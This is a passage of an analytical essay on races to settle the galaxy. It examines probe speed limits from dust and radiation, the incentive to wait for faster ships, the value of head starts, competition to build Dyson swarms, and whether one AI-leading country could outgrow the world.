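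Radiation damage is probably a harder limit than heat. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022) calculate in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* that at 20% of the speed of light, each proton from the interstellar gas hits with 19 million electronvolts and stops within 2.2 millimetres of silicon. A raised rim weighing about 0.2 grams could therefore protect a disc ten centimetres wide that flies edge-on. At γ = 2, or about 87% of the speed of light, each proton would hit with about 940 million electronvolts and could pass through more than a metre of solid material. Each square centimetre of a shield thick enough to stop it would weigh several hundred grams, at least ten times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's whole replicator.

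Without a shield, electronics facing the proton beam at γ = 2 would absorb roughly 10,000 megarads per year of ship time, at the gas density that Lubin and colleagues use. Chips hardened for space typically tolerate about one megarad. The braking fuel could form part of the shield, or a magnetic field might deflect the protons. Sandberg thinks a thick shield or a deflection system could work in principle at modest values of γ.

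Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, propose a lower speed limit. They call interstellar travel safe below γ = 1.3, or 64% of the speed of light, because above that speed, collisions between protons begin to produce pions, which are short-lived particles. Above γ = 9.1, the collisions can also produce antiprotons. But Yurtsever and Wilkinson don't calculate how much damage these particles would do, so a probe might well survive above γ = 1.3, or fail below it for other reasons. They expect much less debris between galaxies, where the ultimate limit may come from the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, which becomes a serious obstacle only near γ = 10⁸.

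### Spare probes and lottery tickets

A group can accept some losses if it sends several probes to each star. If probes face an average of n fatal hits on the way, about one in eⁿ will get through. The group therefore needs about three probes per target if n is 1, 22,000 if n is 10, and 5 × 10²¹ if n is 50. Sandberg concludes that redundancy usually either takes few resources or is hopeless.

Suppose 1% of the mass of interstellar dust were in grains a tenth of a millimetre across. Sandberg's figure for total dust density would then give a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre about a 2% chance of hitting such a grain in 1,000 light years. Over 100,000 light years it would hit a little over two on average, so about ten probes per target would be enough. A probe with a frontal area of one square metre would average more than 200 hits in the first 1,000 light years, and spares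 would not help unless they could survive the impacts.

The richer group could send more probes and fly them slightly faster than its rival would risk. This wouldn't gain it much, since doubling the number of probes offsets only 0.7 more expected fatal hits per probe.

Once both groups are at the ceiling, extra resources can only be used to make more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. He gives the chance of winning as R₁/R₂, which can't be right as printed because it exceeds one for the richer group. If every probe has the same chance of being first, a group's chance of winning is its share of the probes, R₁/(R₁ + R₂). In the example, A would win two-thirds of the stars and B one-third.

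The comparison with a lottery works best when most probes fail. Suppose A sends 20 probes to a star and B sends 10, and each has a 5% chance of arriving. Only A would reach the star 38% of the time, only B 14%, both 26%, and neither 21%. If each probe had a 50% chance of arriving, both groups would almost always get there, at nearly the same moment. The outcome would then depend on small differences in timing or on what happened after they arrived.

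Sandberg also warns that in this gamble, groups at the ceiling may launch probes that will probably fail, because even a poor chance at a star is better than none. The richer group can take the safe targets and leave its rival with the risky ones. Launching first also becomes more tempting, since a head start would break the tie.

### Whether anyone would reach the ceiling

The speed limits in these sources range from 13% of the speed of light, for a 30-gram probe that hits a large grain, to more than γ = 10, for a thin probe limited only by heat. None comes from an experiment with anything like a complete probe. Sandberg expects the safe speed to fall with distance, but says estimating how quickly would require specific models of the probe and its surroundings. The maximum safe speed may be lower for trips to the far side of the galaxy than for trips to nearby stars, and higher for a probe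 that starts outside the galaxy.

How much wealth matters also depends on how heavy a replicator has to be. With Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, an ideal braking rocket and a speed ceiling at γ = 5, launching one probe to each of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way would take just under three minutes of the Sun's output, including their allowances for losses. A group with 1% of the collectors could do it in less than five hours, so even a very unequal division of the Sun's energy would leave both groups at the ceiling. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launch would take the Sun's whole output for 88 years, and the group with 1% would need 8,800 years. Dust grains a tenth of a millimetre across would also pose little danger to probes that heavy, so the ceiling would probably be higher and the richer group could make more use of its extra energy.

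## An early slow launch against a later fast one

When A and B launch on the same day, A's faster probes reach every star first. B can try to make up for this by leaving earlier. Suppose B's probes leave d years before A's, travel at speed v₁ and have L light years to go. A's probes, at speed v₂, still arrive first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The left side is the travel time that A's extra speed saves. At the break-even distance, the saving equals the head start and both groups arrive together.

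Sandberg uses the same inequality as a rule for waiting. A group should delay a launch by d years if the better probes it will have by then would cut the travel time by more than d years. Over a billion light years, an extra 30 centimetres a second makes up for a year's wait. Humanity as a whole loses almost nothing from such a delay, but a group with a rival can lose a star by launching too early or too late.

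### The wait calculation

Centauri Dreams' *The Order of Interstellar Arrival* (2023) recounts A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", in which a crew sleeps all the way to Alpha Centauri and wakes to find a thriving human civilisation whose people had left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes the resulting incentive trap, in which nobody wants to set out while they expect a faster ship to overtake them. He found that if speeds grow steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

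His example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. In the account on the blog Centauri Dreams, the trip would initially take 12,000 years, and speeds double every century. After a wait of 690 years, the trip would take only 100 years, for a total of 790. Leaving slightly earlier shortens the total. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's optimum as a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, or 780 in all. The quoted growth rate is 1.4% a year. If this refers to energy, it matches a doubling of speed every century, because energy grows with the square of speed.

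Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, derives the optimum directly. If a trip would take τ₀ years with today's ships and speed doubles every h years, a ship that leaves after t years arrives after

t + τ₀ × 2^(−t/h)

years in total. This sum is smallest when the remaining trip takes h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. Any longer trip is worth putting off, and any shorter one is not. With a doubling time of a century the threshold is 144 years, which is why Kennedy's best ship travels for about that long.

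Heller puts the doubling time at 15 years, which lowers the threshold to about 22 years. He gets this figure by drawing a line from a steam locomotive in 1804 to the space probe Voyager 1 in 2015. But Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977, and nothing has left the solar system faster since. By this measure, speeds grew somewhat faster than Heller estimates until the 1970s and then stopped growing. Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically change the predictions.

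Speed can't keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also works out a version in which launch energy grows instead. In this version, waiting for a faster ship stops being worthwhile once ships can reach about 20% of the speed of light for a trip to Alpha Centauri, or 57% for a star 16.6 light years away. The threshold rises with distance because a faster ship has more of the journey in which to make up for leaving later.

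An intelligence explosion would make the trap much worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario with a century of progress in a decade, in which speed would double every 18 months instead of every 15 years. By Heller's formula, a group should then wait to launch until it can reach 82% of the speed of light even for Alpha Centauri, and γ = 30 for a star 1,000 light years away. Dust or radiation might well destroy a probe before it reached γ = 30, so in practice the group would wait until its probes could reach the speed ceiling. A group that launched at 20% of the speed of light, two years before a rival that could manage 80%, would be overtaken half a light year from the Sun, an eighth of the way to the nearest star.

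Early launches stay easy to overtake until technological maturity, but maturity comes sooner for near targets than for far ones. For a star ten light years away, a group that can already reach 98% of the speed of light gains nothing by waiting another year, since even light would arrive only two and a half months sooner than its probe. For a star on the far side of the Milky Way, about 75,000 light years away, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as probe speeds are still rising by at least about four kilometres a second each year. A sensible group would therefore launch to nearby stars first and keep improving the probes meant for the rest of the galaxy.

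*On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations* applies similar reasoning to aliens. If their launch speeds kept rising, whether linearly or exponentially, the first of their probes to arrive here would have left well after their programme began.

Several readers of Centauri Dreams objected to Kennedy's assumption of steady growth, and one expected the doubling time to shrink to weeks by 2030. Kennedy replied in the comments that his method also works for accelerating growth, and that it could be crucial in a race between groups because one that leaves at the wrong time may arrive last. In the paper, though, he calls a sudden leap in travel technology unlikely, and an intelligence explosion would be such a leap. His other argument for leaving early holds up better. He argues that growth may slow, in which case those who left early will have chosen well.

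Another reader pointed out that engineers improve machines by building and using them, so if everybody waits, the faster ship never gets built. A group that can spare the energy can send a slow probe now, as a test and as insurance against stalled progress, and a faster one later. Kennedy (2013) notes that voyagers' technology stays fixed once they leave. That is true of a probe's speed, but people at home could still radio it better designs for the industry it will build on arrival.

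### What a head start is worth

Suppose B travels at 91.7% of the speed of light and leaves a year before A, which travels at 98.0%. A catches up by about 26 days for every light year, so B arrives first at every star within about 14 light years. With a ten-year head start, B arrives first within about 142 light years. At Sandberg's density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, spheres with these radii contain about 48 and 48,000 systems. Ten times the radius gives a thousand times as many systems because volume grows with the cube of the radius.

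Even 48,000 systems are less than one in two million of the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars. B would have to leave about 5,300 years before A to be first everywhere in the galaxy. But B started with a third of the resources the two groups had in a single solar system, so 48 whole systems would make it far richer.

However good its technology becomes, A can do little to stop B from reaching the nearest stars first. B's probes fall behind a beam of light by only 33 days per light year, so even a pursuer at light speed would need about 11 light years to make up each year of B's head start. With a one-year start, B would reach about 22 systems first.

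The same head start is worth more when both groups are fast:

| First to leave | Later rival | Break-even distance per year of head start | Systems reached first with a ten-year start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of c | 50% of c | 0.33 light years | 0 |
| 50% of c | 80% of c | 1.3 light years | 40 |
| 80% of c | 99% of c | 4.2 light years | 1,200 |
| 91.7% of c | 98.0% of c | 14 light years | 48,000 |
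| 98.0% of c | 99.5% of c | 64 light years | 4.4 million |

The last figure is somewhat too high, because stars thin out above and below the plane of the galaxy. Even so, a ten-year lead wins millions of systems for probes travelling close to the speed of light, but none for a primitive probe.

These numbers are only for arrivals, and B's one-year lead shrinks to about eight months by Alpha Centauri. If B needs s years at a star before it can hold it, its head start must exceed L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) + s. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone guesses that the first settlers would need about 20 years to build a primitive Dyson swarm, and that fights between spacecraft before then would favour the attacker. On that guess, a one-year or ten-year head start would secure no stars, and a 30-year start would secure those within 142 light years.

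Sandberg concludes that the richer group should launch early only if it expects to gain less speed from further technical progress than from its extra resources. If both groups waited for their technology to mature, the richer one would win everything, so the weaker one has a reason to launch early and in secret. Secrecy would help it mainly in reaching nearby stars. To win a star 14 light years away, the richer group has to respond within a year of the weaker group's launch, but for a star 1,000 light years away it has 70 years to notice and send something faster.

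### A tie at the speed ceiling

If A cannot fly faster than B, the left side of the waiting rule is zero and there is no break-even distance. If both groups travel at the same maximum speed and B leaves a year earlier, B arrives a year earlier at every star in the galaxy. The head start wins B at least 100 billion systems instead of 48, and A's extra wealth can't make up the lost year.

A small lead matters more in this version of the race than in any other. If star systems are also strongly defence-dominant, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* implies that B could keep them indefinitely. Jordan Stone guesses, in a comment on his essay, that MacAskill and Moorhouse think interstellar races matter because of work by Sandberg and Ord. Sandberg's results support that view best when the groups are equally fast. Otherwise, the richer or more advanced group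 can overtake the other almost everywhere.

At a cruising speed of about 294,000 kilometres a second, A could leave a year after B and still reach the far side of the galaxy first with a speed advantage of less than four kilometres a second. Two separately designed fleets would be unlikely to match speeds that closely by accident. A could also make up the year by finding a slightly straighter route.

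The tie is especially doubtful if risk sets the speed ceiling. Sandberg suggests a simple model in which a probe's failure rate grows in proportion to γ^δ, with δ at least 1. Suppose δ is 10, a steep case, and B's probes fly at γ = 5 and meet an average of five fatal hazards each on the way to the far side of the galaxy. A would have to raise γ by only 0.03% to make up the year. About 1.6% fewer of its probes would survive, but it could easily send enough extra probes to compensate. To make up the year on the way to a star 100 light years away, however, A would need γ = 6.9, and its failure rate would be about 25 times B's. B's head start is therefore protected near home but not across the galaxy, where nearly all the stars are. B could take more risk too, but it has to choose its speed first, and A can respond if it learns what B chose.

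No group can exceed the speed of light, however much risk it accepts. If B could travel at γ = 194 or more, a one-year head start would keep it ahead of any pursuer as far as the other side of the Milky Way. But that is about twice the γ at which interstellar gas would heat even Sandberg's thin metre-long rod to the melting point of iron. The tied race therefore requires either extremely tough probes or a speed limit below that of light that is sharp and the same for everyone. A sharp limit is most plausible at technological maturity, when both groups know the best possible design.

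B must also be able to launch to all the stars before A starts launching. With 30-gram replicators that takes only hours, even for a group with 1% of a Dyson swarm. With 500-tonne replicators it takes the Sun's whole output for 88 years, so B could reach at most about one star in 88 with probes sent during its one-year start. A could then begin with the stars B had left for later. The result would depend mostly on how much energy each group had over the next several decades, so wealth would matter again.

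In the tied race, B reaches every star a year before A, so the outcome is close to all or nothing. B can keep the whole galaxy if a year is enough to secure a system, but if that takes 20 years, B can't be sure of keeping any of it. Whether a year is enough depends heavily on how fast a replicator multiplies. By the time A's probe lands, B's settlement will have grown about 4,000-fold if its industry doubles every month, but only twofold if it doubles once a year.

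Finally, the argument depends on A and B still being independent rivals, each free to launch. If A controlled the sunlight or the launchers, B might never be able to launch.

### Gathering resources nearby before launching far

A group with too few resources to fly fast could collect more before setting out. In Sandberg's example, Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and launches at once towards a destination 200 light years away. It travels at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so the same trip would take it 361 years. Instead, it spreads through nearby space at that speed, takes control of the resources it finds, and puts them all into a faster launch.

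The volume that Group 2 controls grows with the cube of the time t it spends gathering resources. Sandberg therefore gives its later probes γ = 1 + kt³, where k depends on the density of resources, the speed of the first expansion and the total mass of the probes. Group 2's arrival time is t plus the travel time at the new speed. It loses to Group 1 if it gathers for less than seven years, because its probes are then too slow, or for more than 40, because even light needs 200 years for the trip and Group 1 arrives after 240. Group 2 does best if it stops after about 12 years. It then arrives 214 years after the start, 26 years before the richer Group 1.

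The seven-year minimum shouldn't be taken literally, because Sandberg treats resources as if they were spread evenly through space. The nearest star is more than four light years away, and Group 2 would need almost eight years to get there. After 12 years it would have travelled about seven light years. At the density Sandberg assumes, a sphere of that radius would contain more than five solar systems' worth of resources, but astronomers know of only three systems in it besides our own, and one of those is a pair of brown dwarfs.

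The gain also disappears if new resources take a long time to put to use. Group 2's advantage in the example is 26 years, so any longer delay between reaching a star and being able to launch with its energy would cancel it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate this delay at about 40 years, so Group 2 would lose the race in Sandberg's example. With a 40-year delay, gathering resources first would lead to an earlier arrival only at destinations more than about 275 light years away. On a journey of two million light years, the delay hardly matters, because the faster launch saves about 400,000 years.

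Waiting to gather more energy helps only if the groups are short of it. The speeds in the example imply that the probes together weigh about as much as everything in a solar system. With much lighter probes, both groups could reach the speed ceiling using only sunlight from home, and Group 2 would lose years without gaining any speed. Even when resources limit speed, a group doesn't need to gather for long. Sandberg calculates that the radius of the region it must harvest grows only with the cube root of γ − 1, so going from γ = 2 to γ = 10 takes a sphere about twice as wide.

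Group 1 can also do the same thing with faster probes. Sandberg calls its direct launch "a major strategic mistake", since it could have claimed the same nearby stars first and then launched farther. At 83% of the speed of light, its probes would reach Alpha Centauri more than two and a half years before Group 2's, and could cover 3.4 times the volume in any given time.

A head start would let the weaker group reach the nearest stars first. In the race between A and B, B's one-year start gives it the 48 systems within 14 light years, the last of which it reaches about 15 years after launching. But A can fly past these systems and settle the stars beyond. Within another four years, A would have as many systems outside that sphere as B had inside it, and from then on A would have more systems to launch from.

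## Building solar collectors around the Sun before leaving for another star

The nearest place to gather resources before leaving for another star is the solar system, and the Sun has 99.8% of its mass. Jordan Stone thinks one actor could win the fight over the Sun's energy, which is part of why he gives the race to the stars little weight.

### Three contests

Stone divides the struggle for the long-term future into three stages. One actor might win control of Earth, probably by having the most powerful AI or mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one actor might take control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, and later by star lifting (removing matter from the Sun to use as fuel). The competition moves on to the rest of the galaxy only if that contest also ends without a winner. Stone thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on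 when AI becomes capable enough.

He illustrates the second stage with a short story. Powerful AI arrives in 2030 and automates robotics. The United States and its partners build bases on the Moon and let private companies sell what they mine in space. One or two companies dominate asteroid mining. About five years before anyone else, one of them starts turning rock into solar panels to power more mining, and nobody catches up.

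*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that fast-moving AI will bring. Asteroids and sunlight are offworld resources too, so the disagreement is partly about where the decisive race would happen.

### Two ways to start

Stone compares two actors who, in about 2040, after an intelligence explosion, both want the whole galaxy. The "Interstellar conqueror" immediately sends a craft to Alpha Centauri, builds a Dyson swarm there and uses it to launch craft to thousands of other stars. The "Sun stealer" mines asteroids in the Solar System, builds its swarm around the Sun and launches from there. Stone expects the Sun stealer to win because it can send probes across the galaxy sooner, needs fewer resources to start and is less exposed to interference. He points out that the conqueror has no swarm to power its first launch.

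If industry grows equally fast in both places, a group that builds a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could begin its mass launch of spacecraft more than 20 years before a group that first travels to Alpha Centauri and builds its swarm there. Even at 20% of the speed of light, the trip would take 22 years. Alpha Centauri's two main stars together shine about twice as brightly as the Sun, but the added light would support only one extra doubling of industry.

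It is less clear who would reach Alpha Centauri first. If the Sun stealer's probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, the trip takes five and a half years, so to arrive first they have to leave no more than about 16 years after the conqueror's craft. A partial swarm would be enough for this. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years, including losses. Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could supply that in a day if they covered seven million square kilometres. An industry that started with one square kilometre would reach that area after about 23 doublings, while a full swarm would take about 55. If the doublings came at a steady pace and the launcher was ready, the Sun stealer would arrive first as long as its full swarm took less than about 40 years to build. Stone gives a range of 20 to 60 years for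 building one.

This comparison favours the conqueror, because it assumes that a craft travelling at 20% of the speed of light can stop, and nobody knows how to do that. Stone says it would be very hard to get the travel time much below 100 years. He cites a proposed antimatter mission that would need about 40 years to cover a third of the distance. If the trip took 100 years, the conqueror would lose even the race to Alpha Centauri.

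The Sun stealer's plan needs fewer resources to start because it can begin with a few collectors, whose energy helps to build the next ones. The conqueror must finish a starship and a launcher, then wait decades before it gains anything.

How easily the Sun stealer could interfere depends on how the craft is propelled. Stone imagines lasers that push it away from the solar system and later slow it down as it approaches Alpha Centauri. If a rival came to dominate the solar system during the journey, it could block the beam, and the craft would fly past its target. Interrupting the launch would be harder because the push could be short. Breakthrough Starshot's lasers were meant to push for only ten minutes, and even at a gentle acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, a craft would reach 20% of the speed of light in ten weeks. A conqueror could avoid both dangers by launching before its rival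 had much power and putting brakes on board. But the brakes would make the craft far heavier, and the conqueror would still have only Earth's energy to launch it.

### How a lead grows

Even a small part of a swarm would produce an enormous amount of energy. Stone says that 0.1% of one would generate 700 million times as much as Earth does, but that figure seems too low. The Sun puts out 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, according to Harrold (2023), in *Dyson Spheres and other Megastructures*. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore about 21 billion times present energy use, or seven billion times if the collectors delivered only a third of the sunlight they caught, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Stone's number is a tenth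 of the lower figure, so he may have misplaced a decimal point, and correcting it would strengthen his argument.

He also says that an actor with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way through the time needed to complete one. This is right if every doubling takes the same time. Growing from 0.1% to a complete swarm takes only the last 10 of the 55 doublings, so reaching 0.1% takes about 82% of the time.

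The collecting area grows because collectors power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors. Stone estimates that an actor who starts this process will have about 80 times its original collecting area after four years and about 150 times after five. By his estimate, a rival starting four years late would have to initially invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader spent $500 million. He also estimates that near the end of construction, after about 36 years, the first mover would have about five times as much energy as the second mover.

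An 80-fold increase in four years means a doubling every 7.6 months. At that rate, an actor that starts a year before its rival has three times as much energy, and a five-fold advantage requires a head start of about a year and a half. The ratio stays constant while both grow at the same rate, but the absolute gap grows from a few square kilometres of collectors at the start to most of the Sun's output at the end.

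An entry cost of $40 billion might not keep a rival out, because several governments spend more than that on their armed forces every year. Stone argues more convincingly that manufacturing and launching $40 billion worth of collectors quickly may be impossible. But a late starter with a better design wouldn't have to match the leader's investment. If it started with the same $500 million and doubled its collectors every three months, it would take a little over two and a half years to overtake a leader that was 80-fold ahead and doubling every 7.6 months.

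### How fast collectors could multiply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked Jordan Stone why construction should take more than 20 years. He pointed out that a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude to match the mass of Mercury, which would take about four years if it doubled every month. Stone agreed that five years to build a collector was much too long for an economy with advanced robots, and guessed that days or weeks might be enough. He expected the speed of construction to be limited instead by a scarce material, such as argon for thrusters or something needed for onboard computers.

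Stone also mistakenly called the five-year delay in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan "essentially the doubling time". Each collector in the plan powers the mining for so many new ones that the swarm doubles roughly every eight or nine months, even though the new ones arrive five years later. Cutting the delay to a few weeks would speed up growth a great deal, but by less than Stone's remark suggests.

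Binder finds that an economy running on today's solar panels, with present techniques but with robots and computers in place of workers, could double about every 17 months at best. Most of the delay comes from the panels, which take more than a year and a half to make up for what went into making them. With free energy, the limit would be about five and a half months. A panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun gets roughly 30 times as much sunlight as one in a desert on Earth, averaged over day and night, so a swarm would grow at closer to the free-energy limit. At that limit, a full swarm would take 25 years, near the bottom of Stone's range.

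Binder also designs a minimal solar power system for Earth, with panels built to last one year instead of 25. The panels use so little material that they generate the energy used to make them within days. Even with factories, transport and delays between steps included, the system could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder warns that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, may limit economic growth more than energy does.

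The next table assumes steady growth from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The last two columns give the leader's energy as a multiple of its rival's.

| Doubling time | Years to 0.1% of a swarm | Years to a full swarm | One-year lead | One-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4,096 | 2.0 |
| 5.5 months | 21 | 25 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
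| 7.6 months | 29 | 35 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 12 months | 45 | 55 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 17 months | 64 | 78 | 1.6 | 1.04 |

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a headline estimate of 12 months for the doubling time of a fully automated economy without further breakthroughs. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* gives about the same doubling time for robot factories that use current physical technology. Neither estimate covers factories in space, which would have to start without suppliers, roads or an atmosphere.

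Materials could also slow the work. Kokotajlo ignored heat, and if Mercury's industry doubled every month, half the planet would have to leave in the final month. The heat on the ground would be more than 20 times worse than under Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, which already looks impossible. He suggested mining cold asteroids instead, which Stone also prefers, but the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Stone describes collectors about a millimetre thick, which would weigh around 2.5 kilograms per square metre if made of glass or silicon. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need more than 40 times the belt's mass. A thousandth of a swarm would need only 4% of it, so asteroids could supply enough collectors to power an economy far larger than Earth's, but enclosing the Sun would require far thinner ones.

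The scarcity of some elements would also rule out some designs. Binder's system uses nearly a gram of copper per watt. At that rate, a swarm delivering a thousandth of the Sun's output would need copper equal to about a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass. Its builders would have to use common elements such as iron, aluminium and silicon instead.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how hard a Dyson swarm would be to build, even under explicit assumptions about the AI systems doing the work. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's study of energy. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, writes in an introductory note that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. Every doubling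 time in the table has the same limitation.

### Whether rivals would wait, or fail to notice

Kokotajlo mainly objects that Stone looks at the wrong growth curve. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably also copy themselves on Earth. Everyone who has them will expand as fast as possible, because falling behind would be disastrous. Kokotajlo agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, which is why he doesn't expect one between powers that have the technology. He writes that if one of them waited a year, it would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

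If he is right, the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. At a doubling time of 7.6 months, a one-month lead gives the leader only 10% more energy than its rival, which is hardly enough to dominate it. If energy doubles every month, the same lead gives the leader twice as much as its rival. Faster growth makes a lead more valuable, but it also gives rivals more reason to start at once.

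Stone replied that the powers might not all turn to space at the same time. A country far behind on Earth could put its effort into collectors while the leader kept building its economy at home. He thinks this might work if the country already had mines and factories in space, if other countries were too busy fighting for survival, if it invested more than anyone else would consider, or if it worked slowly and in secret.

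He thinks there is only about a 20% chance that anyone could keep such a project secret, and even then not for long. He suggests turning thin collectors edge-on to Earth, working on the far side of the Sun, or claiming that the collectors only power a mining operation. Turning them edge-on would rarely work. A collector has to face the Sun, so it is edge-on to Earth only when the Sun and Earth are 90 degrees apart as seen from the collector. Inside Earth's orbit, that happens only briefly. In the asteroid belt it never happens, because the Sun and Earth are never more than about 30 degrees apart. A telescope elsewhere in the solar system could see work on the far side of the Sun, even though Earth could not.

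Disguising the collectors as a mine's power supply is more promising. A mine needs power, so a few square kilometres of panels beside an asteroid would prove nothing. But after about 14 doublings, a quarter of the number needed for a full swarm, the collectors would absorb and give off as much heat as Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, which is too much to pass off as a mine's. They would also have grown about 16,000-fold, so a rival that had no industry in space by the time it noticed would probably be too late.

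Another commenter thought the technology was far too immature for any of this to happen secretly. Few of the machines exist, and the people who work on them are scattered and short of money. The commenter compared going from today's research to a self-replicating factory in deep space with going from a medieval blacksmith to a gigafactory. A coordinated programme larger than Apollo might close the gap quickly, but it would be very conspicuous. This argument is good for the next ten years but weaker after an intelligence explosion, when AI systems inside a single company could do much of the research. Test flights and launches would still be visible.

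### From more energy to control

If one actor has five times its rival's energy when the swarm is complete, the rival still has a sixth of the Sun's output, which is more than three trillion times what humanity uses now. To win the second stage, the leader must be able to stop the rival from using that energy.

Stone suggests that an actor could build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors. This would set off a race towards the Sun until the heat became too hard to shed or the material melted, and he expects the best design to win. At half the distance, a swarm needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same light, but its collectors run about 40% hotter in absolute temperature. Shading also does little harm early on. Collectors at different distances orbit at different speeds, so an inner swarm can't stay in front of a particular target. On average, if the inner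 swarm catches 0.1% of the Sun's light, the outer swarm will lose 0.1% of its own supply.

The remaining option is force. Stone says the leader could destroy the second mover, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but he admits it is unclear exactly how. He guesses that a war between two settled star systems would favour the defender by about five to one, so the five-fold advantage he describes would only just be enough there. But inside the solar system, an attacker's weapons have much less distance to travel, and a half-built swarm may be easier to break.

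Elsewhere, Stone argues that a superintelligent AI on Earth would at first have the advantage in a conflict with one in space. A cheap projectile could wreck a huge, thin structure in orbit. A swarm of separate collectors would be less fragile than the giant laser he had in mind, but it would still be vulnerable in its early years, when it has few collectors. A first mover could therefore lose its swarm before the loop had given it much power.

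Davidson doubts the contest would get this far. He guesses that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. Binder's figures imply a limit on that growth. Covering all of Earth's land with his panels would give about 6,000 trillion watts, eight doublings above present use, while the Sun's full output is another 36 doublings higher. Eight doublings could still be enough if the leader used them to keep everyone else from reaching space. Stone replied that he was open to the second stage not mattering much, but he thought space might add advantages of its own, for example if one actor could shut others out or if growth on Earth slowed.

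### What the weights depend on

Stone assigns weights of about 70% to Earth, 30% to the Sun and a negligible weight to everything beyond, based on his judgement, not a model. These weights depend heavily on how likely a stalemate around the Sun would be, which he doesn't estimate.

If somebody wins on Earth in 70% of cases, the struggle over the Sun begins in the other 30%. For the race to the stars to get less than 1% of the total weight, that struggle would have to end without a winner less than one time in 30. Stone's case for a first-mover advantage doesn't support that much confidence in a winner. He writes only that one actor could gain dominance, and he says that our ability to predict the competition is limited. If one struggle in five ended in stalemate, the race to the stars would be open in 6% of cases, and if half did, in 15%. These figures are upper limits on the race's weight,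 since an open race might still decide nothing.

A stalemate around the Sun may also be more likely than it looks. The second stage begins only if nobody has won on Earth, which would most often happen when the leading powers are closely matched and watching each other. Such powers are unlikely to let one of them build collectors alone for a year. Stone's scenario of a weaker country that turns to space early is an exception, and his second stage depends on such exceptions being common.

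Stone also gives the stars little weight because he doubts that anyone would control the galaxy if several actors each had energy on the scale of a Dyson swarm, since none of them could likely reach every star before the others. But a race can matter without having a single winner. If a difference in launch dates gave one power 60% of the Milky Way's stars instead of 40%, neither side would control the galaxy, but tens of billions of stars would belong to a different power, perhaps permanently. Stone's question of when one actor could take everything leaves out most of the cases in which an interstellar race would have an effect.

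The second and third stages may also overlap. With 30-gram replicators and the other assumptions used earlier, an actor with 0.01% of a swarm could collect enough energy in about three weeks to launch replicators to 100 billion stars. At a doubling time of 7.6 months, it would reach 0.01% more than eight years before it could complete a swarm. Unless the leader had found a way to stop it, a rival a year and a half behind could launch as well, and the leader's advantage around the Sun would become a head start of a year and a half on the way to the stars.

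500-tonne replicators would need decades of the Sun's entire output, so neither side could use them to settle the galaxy from a half-built swarm. Whoever controlled the Sun would then get most of the stars, much as Stone expects.

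## One country outgrows the rest, and a weaker party tries to leave

A country might win control of Earth without fighting anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

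### How a lead in size can grow

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson thinks AI could end this pattern, because an economy that can use its output to buy more labour, in the form of chips and robots, grows faster as it gets bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to raise growth rates much.

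He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose country A starts with 60 units of output, country B starts with 40, and k is 0.001 per year. A then grows at 6% a year at first and B at 4%.

| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
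|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99.2% |

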